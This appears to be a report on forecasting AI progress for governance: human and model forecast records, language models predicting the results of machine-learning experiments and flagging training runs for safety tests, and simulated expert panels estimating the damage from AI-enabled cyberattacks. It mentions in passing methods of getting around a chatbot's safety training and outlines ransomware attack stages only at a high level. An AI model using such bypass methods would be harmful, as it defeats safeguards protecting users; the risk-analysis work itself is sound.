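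An ordinary chatbot did much worse. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. If the event happens, that forecast and a 5% forecast get only slightly different Brier scores, 0.999 and 0.903. The head-to-head score from the FutureEval tournaments would put them 460 points apart, because the 5% forecast gives the event a hundred times the probability.

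In a review of the error, Claude attributed it mainly to not treating the question itself as evidence. People rarely ask whether a 167-year-old problem will be solved in the next 40 days unless they have heard something to suggest it might be. That is a reasonable lesson from this forecast, but it would be a poor general rule for a regulator's forecasting system, because the system would then give higher probabilities to whatever its users were worried about.

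### How well people have forecast AI progress

The overall scores in ForecastBench and FutureEval combine questions about AI with questions on other topics, so they can't show whether bots are worse at forecasting AI. The record of human forecasts is more informative. Around the end of 2024, the group AI Digest surveyed 421 people, who forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most were fairly junior and had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what happened.

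| Human forecasts for the end of 2025 | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
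| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, but the FrontierMath one is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best score from 2% to 24%. About two thirds of the respondents answered after the announcement, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure instead of the correct one for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure gives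 $19.2 billion, which is still too low.

The institute's panel began forecasting in 2025, and its benchmark forecasts were much less accurate. Todd (2026), a member of the panel, reviews its results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd forecast a best FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel did. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, again well above the panel's average, and AI reached 53% a year early. Most of the panel expected models to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and models did so in April.

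The AI Digest respondents and a panel of experts and superforecasters forecast scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, within about eight months of each other. The AI Digest respondents expected 40% by the end of 2025. The panel had more recent evidence and mostly expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. It was therefore possible to predict FrontierMath scores.

The panel's worst forecasts covered revenue as well as technical tests. Its superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The panel also forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives the median answers as 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The institute published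 those dates in February 2026, and in July it announced that AI had probably matched the superforecasters.

Forecasts about mathematics were the least accurate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. Just before the Riemann hypothesis was settled, Metaculus forecasters expected it to remain open until about 2035, although Mowshowitz notes that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date. Metaculus' related question, *When will AI solve a Millennium problem* (2024), had a median of December 2035, but only 17 people gave forecasts, and the question required the AI to work independently and the solution to appear in a peer-reviewed publication.

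Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done quite well. Astral Codex Ten also says that AI experts have outperformed superforecasters on AI in the past. On the Millennium question, however, the two groups' medians were practically identical. Forecasters of every kind correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic growth so far.

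### Whether the misses amount to one error

Some of the experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten don't think forecasting AI is a special problem. AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a forecaster who misjudges the general pace will get many questions wrong at once. On this view, people made one large mistake about AI progress between 2022 and 2026, and there is no particular reason to expect the next one to be in the same direction.

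Suppose a forecaster gives each of twenty AI milestones a 5% chance of happening. If the milestones are independent and the forecasts are right, one will happen on average. The chance that five or more happen is about 0.3%, so that result would be strong evidence that the forecaster underestimated AI progress.

Now suppose that all twenty milestones depend on one new training method, which has a 5% chance of working. The expected number of milestones reached is still one, but there is a 95% chance that none are reached and a 5% chance that all twenty are. The forecaster's average Brier score will be 0.0025, which is excellent, if none are reached and 0.9025, which is very poor, if all are. The expected score is 0.0475, the same as with independent milestones. In this case, twenty misses are no stronger evidence of bad forecasting than one miss would be.

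Real milestones fall between these extremes. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of *r*, then *n* forecasts carry about as much information about calibration as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Twenty forecasts are therefore equivalent to about four independent ones if the correlation is 0.2, and to about two if it is 0.5. This makes a long list of failed AI forecasts much weaker evidence than it looks, especially if most of them concern the same 18 months.

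Correlation doesn't fully explain the 2025 survey's errors, though. Respondents' forecasts were too low for Cybench and revenue, too high for SWE-bench and public concern, and almost exactly right for two other benchmarks. A single misjudgment of the pace of AI would not produce that pattern.

The timing of forecasts also matters, because someone who recognizes one big mistake should stop missing in the same direction. Todd seems to have done this, and reports more accurate forecasts after correcting two errors at the end of 2025. The superforecasters who gave a 10% chance to AI solving another Millennium problem had just seen it solve one, and their forecast was still too low. This miss is harder to attribute to a surprise that nobody had yet had a chance to learn from, though a single miss doesn't prove anything, since events with a 10% chance do happen.

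### Base rates when a trend is steep

The other explanation is that the usual forecasting method fails for AI. Good forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it a little for what is different now. On AI, people who reasoned from a big idea, such as the steady gains from training larger models on more data, may have done better.

For the Millennium problems, for example, the usual method produces a low forecast. One problem was solved in the 26 years after the prizes began, which is about 4% a year, or 2% for half a year. Mayland thinks even this rate is too high because the problems are much older than the prizes, roughly 100 years old on average. Seven problems over 100 years make 700 problem-years with one solution, so the chance that one of the remaining six is solved in a given year is a little under 1%. A forecaster who gave 5% for the second half of 2026 would already have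 been several times above the base rate and might have thought the forecast bold. But both base rates describe mathematicians working without AI, and that had changed. Mayland's much higher figure for 2030 came mainly from a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from a solution.

AI forecasters may be more prone to this problem than people are. According to Telling the Future, their great advantage is that they have time to ground almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates. This works well when the past is a good guide, as it is for Ethiopian elections. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment told the New York Times that when data are sparse and conditions are changing, "machines are backward looking by definition". Hatch's company sells human forecasts, and the human superforecasters missed the same developments, but his description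 fits at least one AI forecast. When FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance of halving the rate of colds by 2040, its explanation called this an "extraordinarily high bar" without "transformative AI acceleration". The explanation mentioned that AI might speed up medical research, but the forecast apparently didn't account for it. A forecaster that underestimates AI may therefore also be wrong about medicine, energy or anything else that AI could change by 2040.

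Contests can reward this habit for years. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. One forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0%. In each quiet year, the second forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.0004, so after 49 quiet years that forecaster leads by about 0.02. If the catastrophe comes in the fiftieth year, the first forecaster gains 0.04 and takes the lead, but until then anyone choosing between them by score would have picked the wrong one.

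However, a steep trend alone doesn't make forecasts wrong. The AI Digest respondents correctly predicted that FrontierMath scores would rise from 2% to 40% in a year. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations given for Cybench forecasts and found that some forecasters had not extended the existing trend at all, reasoning instead that the test was hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on hacking tests, a reason unrelated to base rates.

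Extending the trend doesn't help much if the trend changes. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd's early forecasts were often halfway between the old rate and the new one, in case the faster rate was temporary. Todd also misread what steady progress looks like. If a score grows in proportion to its current level, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a test that seems to be stuck near zero can be solved quite suddenly. (This can't continue near 100%, which may be why people who expected SWE-bench Verified to keep climbing were disappointed.)

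Mathematical milestones had no trend line to extend, because partial progress towards proving something like the Riemann hypothesis can't be measured. The closest substitute was FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard questions with known answers. In mathematics, the gap between answering such questions and having new ideas turned out to be small, and smaller than Todd expected. But the size of the gap was uncertain beforehand, and the same uncertainty will arise whenever someone tries to infer from a test score that a model can do something dangerous.

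This makes the second explanation partly right. Base rates from before AI could do a task are a poor guide to when it will do the task, and some forecasters gave them too much weight. But people with a big theory aren't necessarily better forecasters. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, has been among the most accurate forecasts, and its creators estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the speed it predicted. However, a review of past futurists by the writer Dan Luu, cited in *Hurdles of using forecasting*, found that people who applied one big idea to everything usually predicted badly, even when the idea was correct.

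### Telling a model to assume fast progress

If AI forecasters are too conservative about AI, the simplest remedy would be to tell them so. Astral Codex Ten suggested a prompt in which the model pretends to agree with people who expect very rapid progress, such as the AI Futures Project, and then answers the question. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute replied that this doesn't work because the model gives higher estimates on every AI-related question without working out what fast progress would imply for each. They said this in conversation, and Astral Codex Ten gives no figures, so it isn't clear how much higher the estimates were or which models the experts meant.

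In the 2025 survey, raising all seven forecasts in the table would have made the ones for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue more accurate. It would have made the SWE-bench and public-concern forecasts less accurate, since both were already too high, and it would have worsened a nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath. A forecaster who understood a world of fast progress would expect revenue to grow much faster than public concern, and benchmark gains to slow near the top of the scale.

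People who sincerely believe in fast progress haven't forecast better either. The AI Futures Project found that respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well in its survey as those who expected it later. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, reviewed the survey forecasts in Planned Obsolescence and found them too high on nearly every benchmark and far too low on revenue, at $17 billion. Cotra predicted that in 2026 AI probably still wouldn't be able to write, from scratch, a publishable paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once.

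Another option is to ask a conditional question, such as whether a given safety rule would be useful if superhuman AI arrived by 2030. This at least specifies which scenario the model should consider. But AI forecasters have been weak on conditional questions, and whatever makes them underestimate AI could also distort their predictions about a world in which it has advanced quickly.

### Setting a date for a threshold

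People have already tried to forecast when AI models will cross some of the capability thresholds that companies use. The AI Digest survey included three risk levels from OpenAI's safety framework that could be checked at the end of 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the model autonomy level would do the same, and a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three rose, and the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to measure anyone's skill, but a company that relied on the 30% forecast could easily have put off its biosecurity work.

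A model met OpenAI's definition of high risk if it could either help an expert develop a novel threat or give meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many respondents argued, correctly as far as Epoch AI knows, that models would struggle with truly novel threats, but they paid too little attention to the second condition, which was easier to meet. When a threshold has several sufficient conditions, forecasters should estimate a separate date for each, because the threshold is crossed as soon as any one of them is met.

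Errors about the speed of a trend also grow the further ahead the forecast date is. Say that a capability has to double four times to reach a threshold, and a forecaster expects each doubling to take seven months, so the forecast date is 28 months away. If the new security measures take a year to build, the company can wait 16 months before starting. But if the doublings really take four months each, the model reaches the threshold after 16 months, on the day the work begins, and the company spends the next year without the protection it promised. If they take ten months each, an equal error in the other direction, the company finishes the security measures a year early, which wastes some money but is a much less serious mistake.

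For this reason, the company should plan around the probability of crossing the threshold before its safeguards could be ready, rather than a median date. It should start work when that probability is high enough to justify the cost. Suppose starting is justified at 10% or above, and an AI forecaster gives 5%. If forecasts of AI milestones understate the odds by a factor of three, the corrected odds are 3 to 19 rather than 1 to 19. That is a probability of about 14%, so the company should start. Nobody has established the right factor, and the failure of the fast-progress prompt suggests that the same factor shouldn't be applied to every forecast. But the company can check whether its decision would change across a plausible range of factors.

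The company also has better evidence than any outside forecaster. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a model the public had never used, and a system searching the web in August could not have found that model's test results. This may partly explain why company leaders' predictions have held up comparatively well, although they also have products to sell. A regulator who relies on an AI forecaster with access only to public sources will get a date based on the most recently released models, but a model already running inside a company may be the one that crosses the threshold.

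## Predicting the results of machine-learning experiments

Much of AI progress comes from small experiments. A researcher changes a model's training code or data, trains the model again, and keeps the change if the score improves. Predicting these results is the most direct test of whether AI can foresee steps in AI development, because results come back within minutes or days and researchers can score hundreds of predictions. In one such test in October 2026, the best model correctly predicted 82% of the time whether a change would help or hurt. It was much worse at predicting the size of the effect, and it usually underestimated the largest effects.

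### A test on 269 small changes

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) used eight past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, with tasks like detecting toxic comments, identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. For each task, they chose a working program that scored near the middle of the leaderboard. Three language models each proposed four changes to it, then two follow-ups to each change, for a total of 288 proposals across the eight tasks. The model that proposed a change also wrote the code, and each run could last at most 15 minutes. To get failures as well as successes, the researchers asked for improvements half the time and for plausible ideas that would make the score worse the other half. They dropped 19 proposals because a run failed or a model gave no usable prediction, leaving 269.

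The researchers then gave five models the program, its score, the proposed change and the new code, and had them predict the new score. Because the taxi-fare and toxic-comment tasks use different scoring scales, the researchers divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the changes on the same task. A scaled change of 1 is therefore about as large as the typical spread of score changes on that task.

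Two numbers summarize each model's predictions. R-squared measures how closely the predictions follow the results. It is 1 if all the points lie on a straight line when predictions are plotted against results, and 0 if the predictions carry no information about the results. The slope is how much the prediction rises, on average, when the actual change is larger by 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions for large changes are too small.

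| Model | R-squared | Slope | Correct direction | R-squared divided by slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.62 |

If a change improves the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations on average (2 × 0.61), and Kimi K3 predicts less than half that.

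Individual predictions vary a lot around these averages. For a task that involved predicting which online requests for a free pizza would succeed, one proposal was to tell the program whether the giver's username was known. This presumably almost reveals whether the request succeeded, and it improved the score by 2.75. Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96, while Kimi K3 predicted a worse score. For a task on dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in a setting that keeps a model's weights small, and predicted that this would worsen the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a worse score, with a change of −1.29, but the score improved by 1.00.

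Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. Opus 5.5 had an R-squared of 0.94 on toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. Each task had only about 34 changes, so one or two extreme results can shift these figures a lot, and the true differences may be smaller. Still, a company that checked its forecaster on one kind of experiment couldn't assume it would do as well on another.

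An R-squared of 0.49 is already useful for choosing experiments. If predictions and results follow bell curves, the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks first out of many will beat the average idea by about 70% as much as the best idea would. A model's favoritism toward its own ideas would be a serious problem, because companies would often ask a model about changes it had proposed, but Bansal and colleagues found none. After adjusting for each model's general optimism, models rated their own ideas only 0.01 standard deviations higher than other models did (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08).

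Having proposed an experiment doesn't seem to help a model much in predicting its result. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had AI agents read recent papers, propose 415 small experiments and forecast whether each result would pass a threshold the agent had chosen. The agents beat a base rate, but they were not measurably more accurate than a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the proposals, not the agent's notes or literature search.

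### Why large changes get small predictions

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. They do, but so would a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Suppose a change is equally likely to improve the score by 2 or by 0, and nothing in the code shows which. The best prediction is 1, which is too low if the change works and too high if it doesn't. Anyone who looks only at the changes that worked will therefore find that the forecaster underestimated all of them.

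A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if the actual changes average 1.2 whenever it predicts 1.2, and likewise for every other size. Its slope then equals its R-squared. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with Opus 5.5's R-squared would therefore have a slope of 0.49. Opus 5.5's slope is 0.61, so the changes it predicts are slightly too large, given their accuracy. The last column of the table gives the average actual change per unit of predicted change, assuming that both average roughly zero. When Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of 1.2, the actual improvement averages about 1.0.

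A company therefore can't fix the problem by scaling up all its predictions. That would make the typical prediction worse and still not show which of the changes predicted at 1.2 will turn out to be 2. The forecaster needs more information to tell them apart. Some of the error may also be random variation in training. The researchers ran each change only once, so they don't know how well a perfect forecaster could do. More reasoning helped somewhat, raising Opus 5.5's R-squared from 0.35 at the lowest setting to 0.49 at the highest, but it made little difference for the two weakest models.

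### Learning from past experiments

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) tested whether models could predict which of two competing research ideas had done better on a set of benchmarks. The pairs came from published papers, and one example is two methods of getting around a chatbot's safety training. Without training for this task, leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding relevant papers. It chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

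On 45 pairs about language processing, the system got 64.4% right (29 pairs), while the majority vote of five human experts got 48.9% (22 pairs). Chance could explain that gap, and the human score rises to 60% (27 pairs) if the most accurate expert on each topic is picked after seeing the results. The evidence that training helped is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the system was better than experts. On 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, which no model could have read about, the system scored 63.6%.

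Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) got a similar improvement from a far smaller model in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 20% to 77%, while GPT-5 scored 61% without this training. Random guessing scores 25%, because the model had to choose the right idea twice, once with the two ideas in each order. The initial score of 20% suggests that the untrained model often chose an idea by its position instead of its content.

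The 77% is also less impressive than it looks, because the test ideas came from the same leaderboards as the training ideas. On newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the same trained model scored 46%, no better than GPT-5. Training on past results seems to help a model predict similar experiments much more than it helps with experiments in general.

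A model can also use past results without training if they are in its prompt. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Amazon did this in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, using 2,653 records of experiments that had taken about 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The records came from nine research settings, including training small language models from scratch, improving a model's coding and making a model run faster. The researchers measured how well Claude Opus 5 ranked proposed changes, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one no better than chance.

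Giving the models records from the same setting raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models ranked changes slightly better with records (0.64) than the strongest did without them (0.62). Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort to the maximum improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort brought it to 0.89.

Records from other settings also improved the rankings, from 0.63 to 0.73, but they reduced the average error in the predicted gain by only about 7%, compared with 30% to 90% for records from the same setting. This limits how much past experiments can help predict large gains. A company has plenty of records for routine adjustments to a familiar training method, but none from the same setting when it first tries a new method, which is when large gains may be most likely.

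### Larger training runs

Fifteen-minute Kaggle programs are very different from the training of a leading AI model. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a somewhat closer match, 682 real training runs of language models from public logs. A forecaster saw the first 20% of each run, along with its settings and code, and predicted the rest. The score is 0 for repeating the last observed value and 1 for a perfect forecast.

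GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 at predicting loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. That was only slightly better than the 0.62 scored by a curve-fitting program that was given no information about the experiment. The language models had a clearer advantage in reinforcement learning, where training rewards a model for successful outputs and progress is more erratic. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43, and the best curve fitter scored 0.13. On runs that members of the public had logged less thoroughly, Opus 5 scored 0.31.

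The researchers trained some of the runs themselves, and in half of these they froze part of the model partway through training, after the portion that the forecasters saw. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and correctly predicted which run in each of the 36 pairs would end with the lower loss. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that freezing would raise the loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116. So a model can get the size of an effect nearly right when it has a description of the change. But all 36 pairs tested the same change, with different settings and random starting points, so the results are closer to one correct prediction than to 36 independent ones.

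Runs that went wrong were harder to predict. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the language models caught 36% of failures in advance, no better than a simple statistical model. At that rate, a safety team trying to spot unusual runs from their training logs would miss most of them.

AI models are slowly getting better at predicting the results of machine-learning experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested their predictions on 1,173 experiments from *TasteVal*, a benchmark in which AI systems and human experts design experiments that run on a single H100 chip. A forecaster that repeats the previous score has an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation would leave even a perfect forecaster with an error of at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. If the trend continues, they will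 have closed 90% of it by October 2030.

AI systems are improving much faster at designing machine-learning experiments than at predicting their results. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models have doubled their efficiency with computing time every three months since December 2025, and that Claude Opus 5.5 now needs less than half as much computing time as the best human experts to reach comparable scores. AI systems may therefore be able to speed up AI development considerably before they can predict the results of most experiments.

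### Choosing which runs need extra safety testing

An AI company could ask a model to predict the gain from each planned training run, then give extra safety tests to the runs with large predicted gains. How well this works depends on the cutoff for predicted gain. Suppose the company's forecaster is as good as Opus 5.5 was on the Kaggle tasks, and that predictions and results follow bell curves centered on zero. If the company wants to catch gains of two standard deviations and sets the cutoff at two, it will catch about 10% of the runs whose true gain is two standard deviations. With a cutoff of 0.5 standard deviations, it will catch about 88% of them, but it will have to test 28% of all its runs.

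The lower cutoff is sensible if missing a dangerous model would be much worse than running an extra test. The exact percentages would differ in practice, because most of the changes Bansal and colleagues tested had little effect and a few had very large ones. The company could also flag runs the forecaster is unsure about. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two machine-learning programs, and the models were right more often when they were more confident. But in *SciPredict*, which tested predictions of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) found that models were right only about 20% of the time, however confident they were.

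These studies predict scores on tests chosen beforehand, and none of them tries to predict a dangerous capability. Capability thresholds, however, concern what a model would enable people to do. A forecast that a training run will reduce loss by 0.1 doesn't show whether the finished model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A company would need separate evidence linking the score to the capability, and that link could be weakest for a new training method.

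Forecasts of overall progress may be more accurate than forecasts of single experiments. If a company's gains come from a hundred small changes and the errors in predicting them are unrelated, many of the errors will cancel out, so the predicted total could be fairly accurate even if most of the individual predictions are poor. This won't work if the forecaster makes the same mistake about every change, as human forecasters may have done about the general pace of AI, or if most of the gain comes from one unexpected success. Bansal and colleagues leave forecasting sequences of changes to future work.

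Companies don't appear to rely on AI for such decisions yet. Kanke cites a METR assessment of AI agents inside four leading companies, which found no sign that the companies let agents decide what to research or how to divide the budget. A company could start by recording a prediction before every large run and comparing it with the result, without using the prediction in any decision. After a year, the company would know how often its forecaster missed large gains on its own models, which it can't learn from public studies. A regulator would need access to those records to make or check similar forecasts, because public experiments are mostly much smaller and come from other settings.

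Better predictions would also speed up AI development, since companies that can identify failures in advance can use their computing power for the experiments that work. Wang and colleagues warn that their method could speed up capabilities research as easily as safety research, and that it favors organizations with large archives of past experiments. Leading companies already track how far AI can automate AI research as part of their safety frameworks, and a model that could reliably predict the results of large training runs would be closer to automating that research.

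## Simulated expert panels for estimating the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Very little data connects an AI model's score on a hacking test to the damage the model would help criminals do, so risk analysts ask experts to estimate the connection. Expert panels are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried replacing the experts with language models playing their roles. These simulated panels give probabilities close to those from human panels, but differ more on quantities, such as how many criminals would use a new tool. Nobody has yet checked either kind of panel's estimates against real AI-enabled attacks.

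### From a test score to a sum of money

The French nonprofit SaferAI wants AI companies to measure risk the way the aviation industry does. US rules allow a failure at most once in a billion flight hours if it would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes how to get a comparable number for AI.

The analyst first picks one narrow scenario that specifies an attacker, a target and a type of attack. In one of SaferAI's scenarios, a gang of about ten professional criminals breaks into a small company through internet-facing software, copies and encrypts the company's files, and demands a ransom.

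Next, the analyst splits the yearly damage into four factors: the number of gangs, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. To succeed, an attacker must complete a series of steps, such as breaking in, gaining administrator privileges and moving to other machines. Experts estimate the chance of completing each step given that the earlier ones succeeded, so the analyst can multiply these chances to get the overall chance of success.

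The analyst then sets a baseline value for each factor, assuming AI gives attackers no real help. The figures come from police forces, government agencies and security companies, and mostly describe the years before criminals used AI widely.

To account for AI, the analyst ties each factor to a benchmark. SaferAI used Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to find them. For each of five tasks of increasing difficulty, experts re-estimate the factor, supposing that criminals have an AI that can solve that task and nothing harder. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. These estimates form a lookup table, so a company testing a new model can find the hardest task the model solves and look up the estimates without consulting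 the experts again.

Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. The results form a distribution of possible yearly damage, which is wide if the experts are unsure or disagree.

### How errors multiply

As an invented example, suppose 200 gangs each attempt 50 attacks a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. That makes 200 successful attacks and $100 million in damage a year.

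If a panel sets each of the four factors 1.5 times too high, its total is about five times too high (1.5⁴), at $506 million. If it sets each factor 1.5 times too low, the total is about $20 million. The two totals differ by a factor of about 26, even though none of the individual estimates would look unreasonable. Errors in different directions partly cancel, so if the four errors are unrelated, the typical error in the total is only a factor of about 2.25 (1.5²). But simulated experts that all run on the same language model may well make related errors.

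The 2% is also sensitive to small errors in the estimates for each step. An attack with five steps that each succeed 46% of the time succeeds about 2% of the time overall. If the experts put each step at 50%, the overall chance is about 3%, so an error of four percentage points per step increases the estimated damage by about half.

A panel's estimate of the ratio of damage with AI to damage without it can be more reliable than its estimate of either total, because an error that scales both totals equally doesn't change the ratio. If AI raises the damage in the example from $100 million to $250 million, a panel that overestimates the cost of each attack by a factor of two, both with and without AI, will still find that AI multiplies the damage by 2.5. But it will put the extra damage at $300 million instead of $150 million, and a regulator has to weigh the extra damage, rather than the ratio,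 against the cost of acting.

### People and language models on the same attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company.

SaferAI collected estimates from cybersecurity experts in a Delphi study. In the standard version, experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the group's numbers and reasons, and revise their estimates. In SaferAI's version, superforecasters led an online discussion between two rounds. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates per round, with ranges and reasons. There was only one such study because it took about eight weeks and cost around $10,000.

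For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five expert roles. The model answered in a single round, because early experiments with a second round hadn't changed the quality of the estimates much. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values. The simulated panel also estimated the small-company scenario, so its estimates can be compared directly with people's for that one scenario.

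The simulated panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. If the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the harm per attack were all 70% lower, the total harm would be 2.7% (0.3³) of the human experts' figure. The actual gap was smaller, but the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases total damage was still sometimes at least ten times the simulated panel's.

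The human estimates are not a reliable standard either. The nine experts disagreed most about the same quantities, especially for very capable AI. One apparently ignored the baseline and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. Experts should also have given wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's. The correlation between this distance and the width of their ranges averaged 0.38 and was as low as 0.08 for one expert, so some were probably too confident.

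Malcolm Murray, who led the project, and his colleagues also found that the language model's estimates sometimes fell as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This was inconsistent with the prompt, which stated that the AI could do the named task and everything easier. The model may have given too much weight to whether the named task resembled the attack, or the researchers may have ranked the tasks' difficulty incorrectly. The five roles also disagreed less than the human experts did. The human experts were less certain about AI systems that didn't exist yet, whereas the simulated panel was about equally certain about all the systems.

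The oddest results came from the scenarios for state spying and for ransomware against large companies, where the simulated panel's estimates implied that the AI of late 2025 would reduce the damage. This was partly because the model predicted that AI tools would mislead skilled hackers or slow them down. The rest of the implied reduction arose because some baseline ranges were lopsided, with a small chance of a very high value, and the model often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones.

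If a hypothetical attack costs $1 million nine times out of ten and $20 million the tenth time, its average cost is $2.9 million. A panel that estimates "about $1 million" and leaves out the expensive case lowers the average by almost two thirds without predicting that attacks will become less harmful. Comparing the AI estimate with the baseline doesn't remove this error, because only the baseline includes the expensive case.

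Other problems would remain even with perfect experts. The nine models assume that defenders don't react and that criminals have full access to the AI, with no working safeguards. They also leave out the likelihood that more gangs will try an attack once it becomes profitable. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can help show which attacks deserve attention first. That seems right where the estimated effects of AI differ most between attacks. AI increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most in phishing, where the panel's reasons (AI writes personalized emails and gathers information about victims) are easy to check.

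### Scalable Delphi

The SaferAI comparison covers one attack and one language model. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated panels more widely. (Fritz also worked on the nine SaferAI models, so the two projects are not fully independent.)

Each simulated panel has five members, all running on the same language model but with different roles, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer. Each member reads the evidence and gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons. Another run of the model acts as mediator and summarizes the numbers and the arguments on each side without saying who made them. The members then revise their estimates, and the panel's answer is usually the average or median of the revised estimates.

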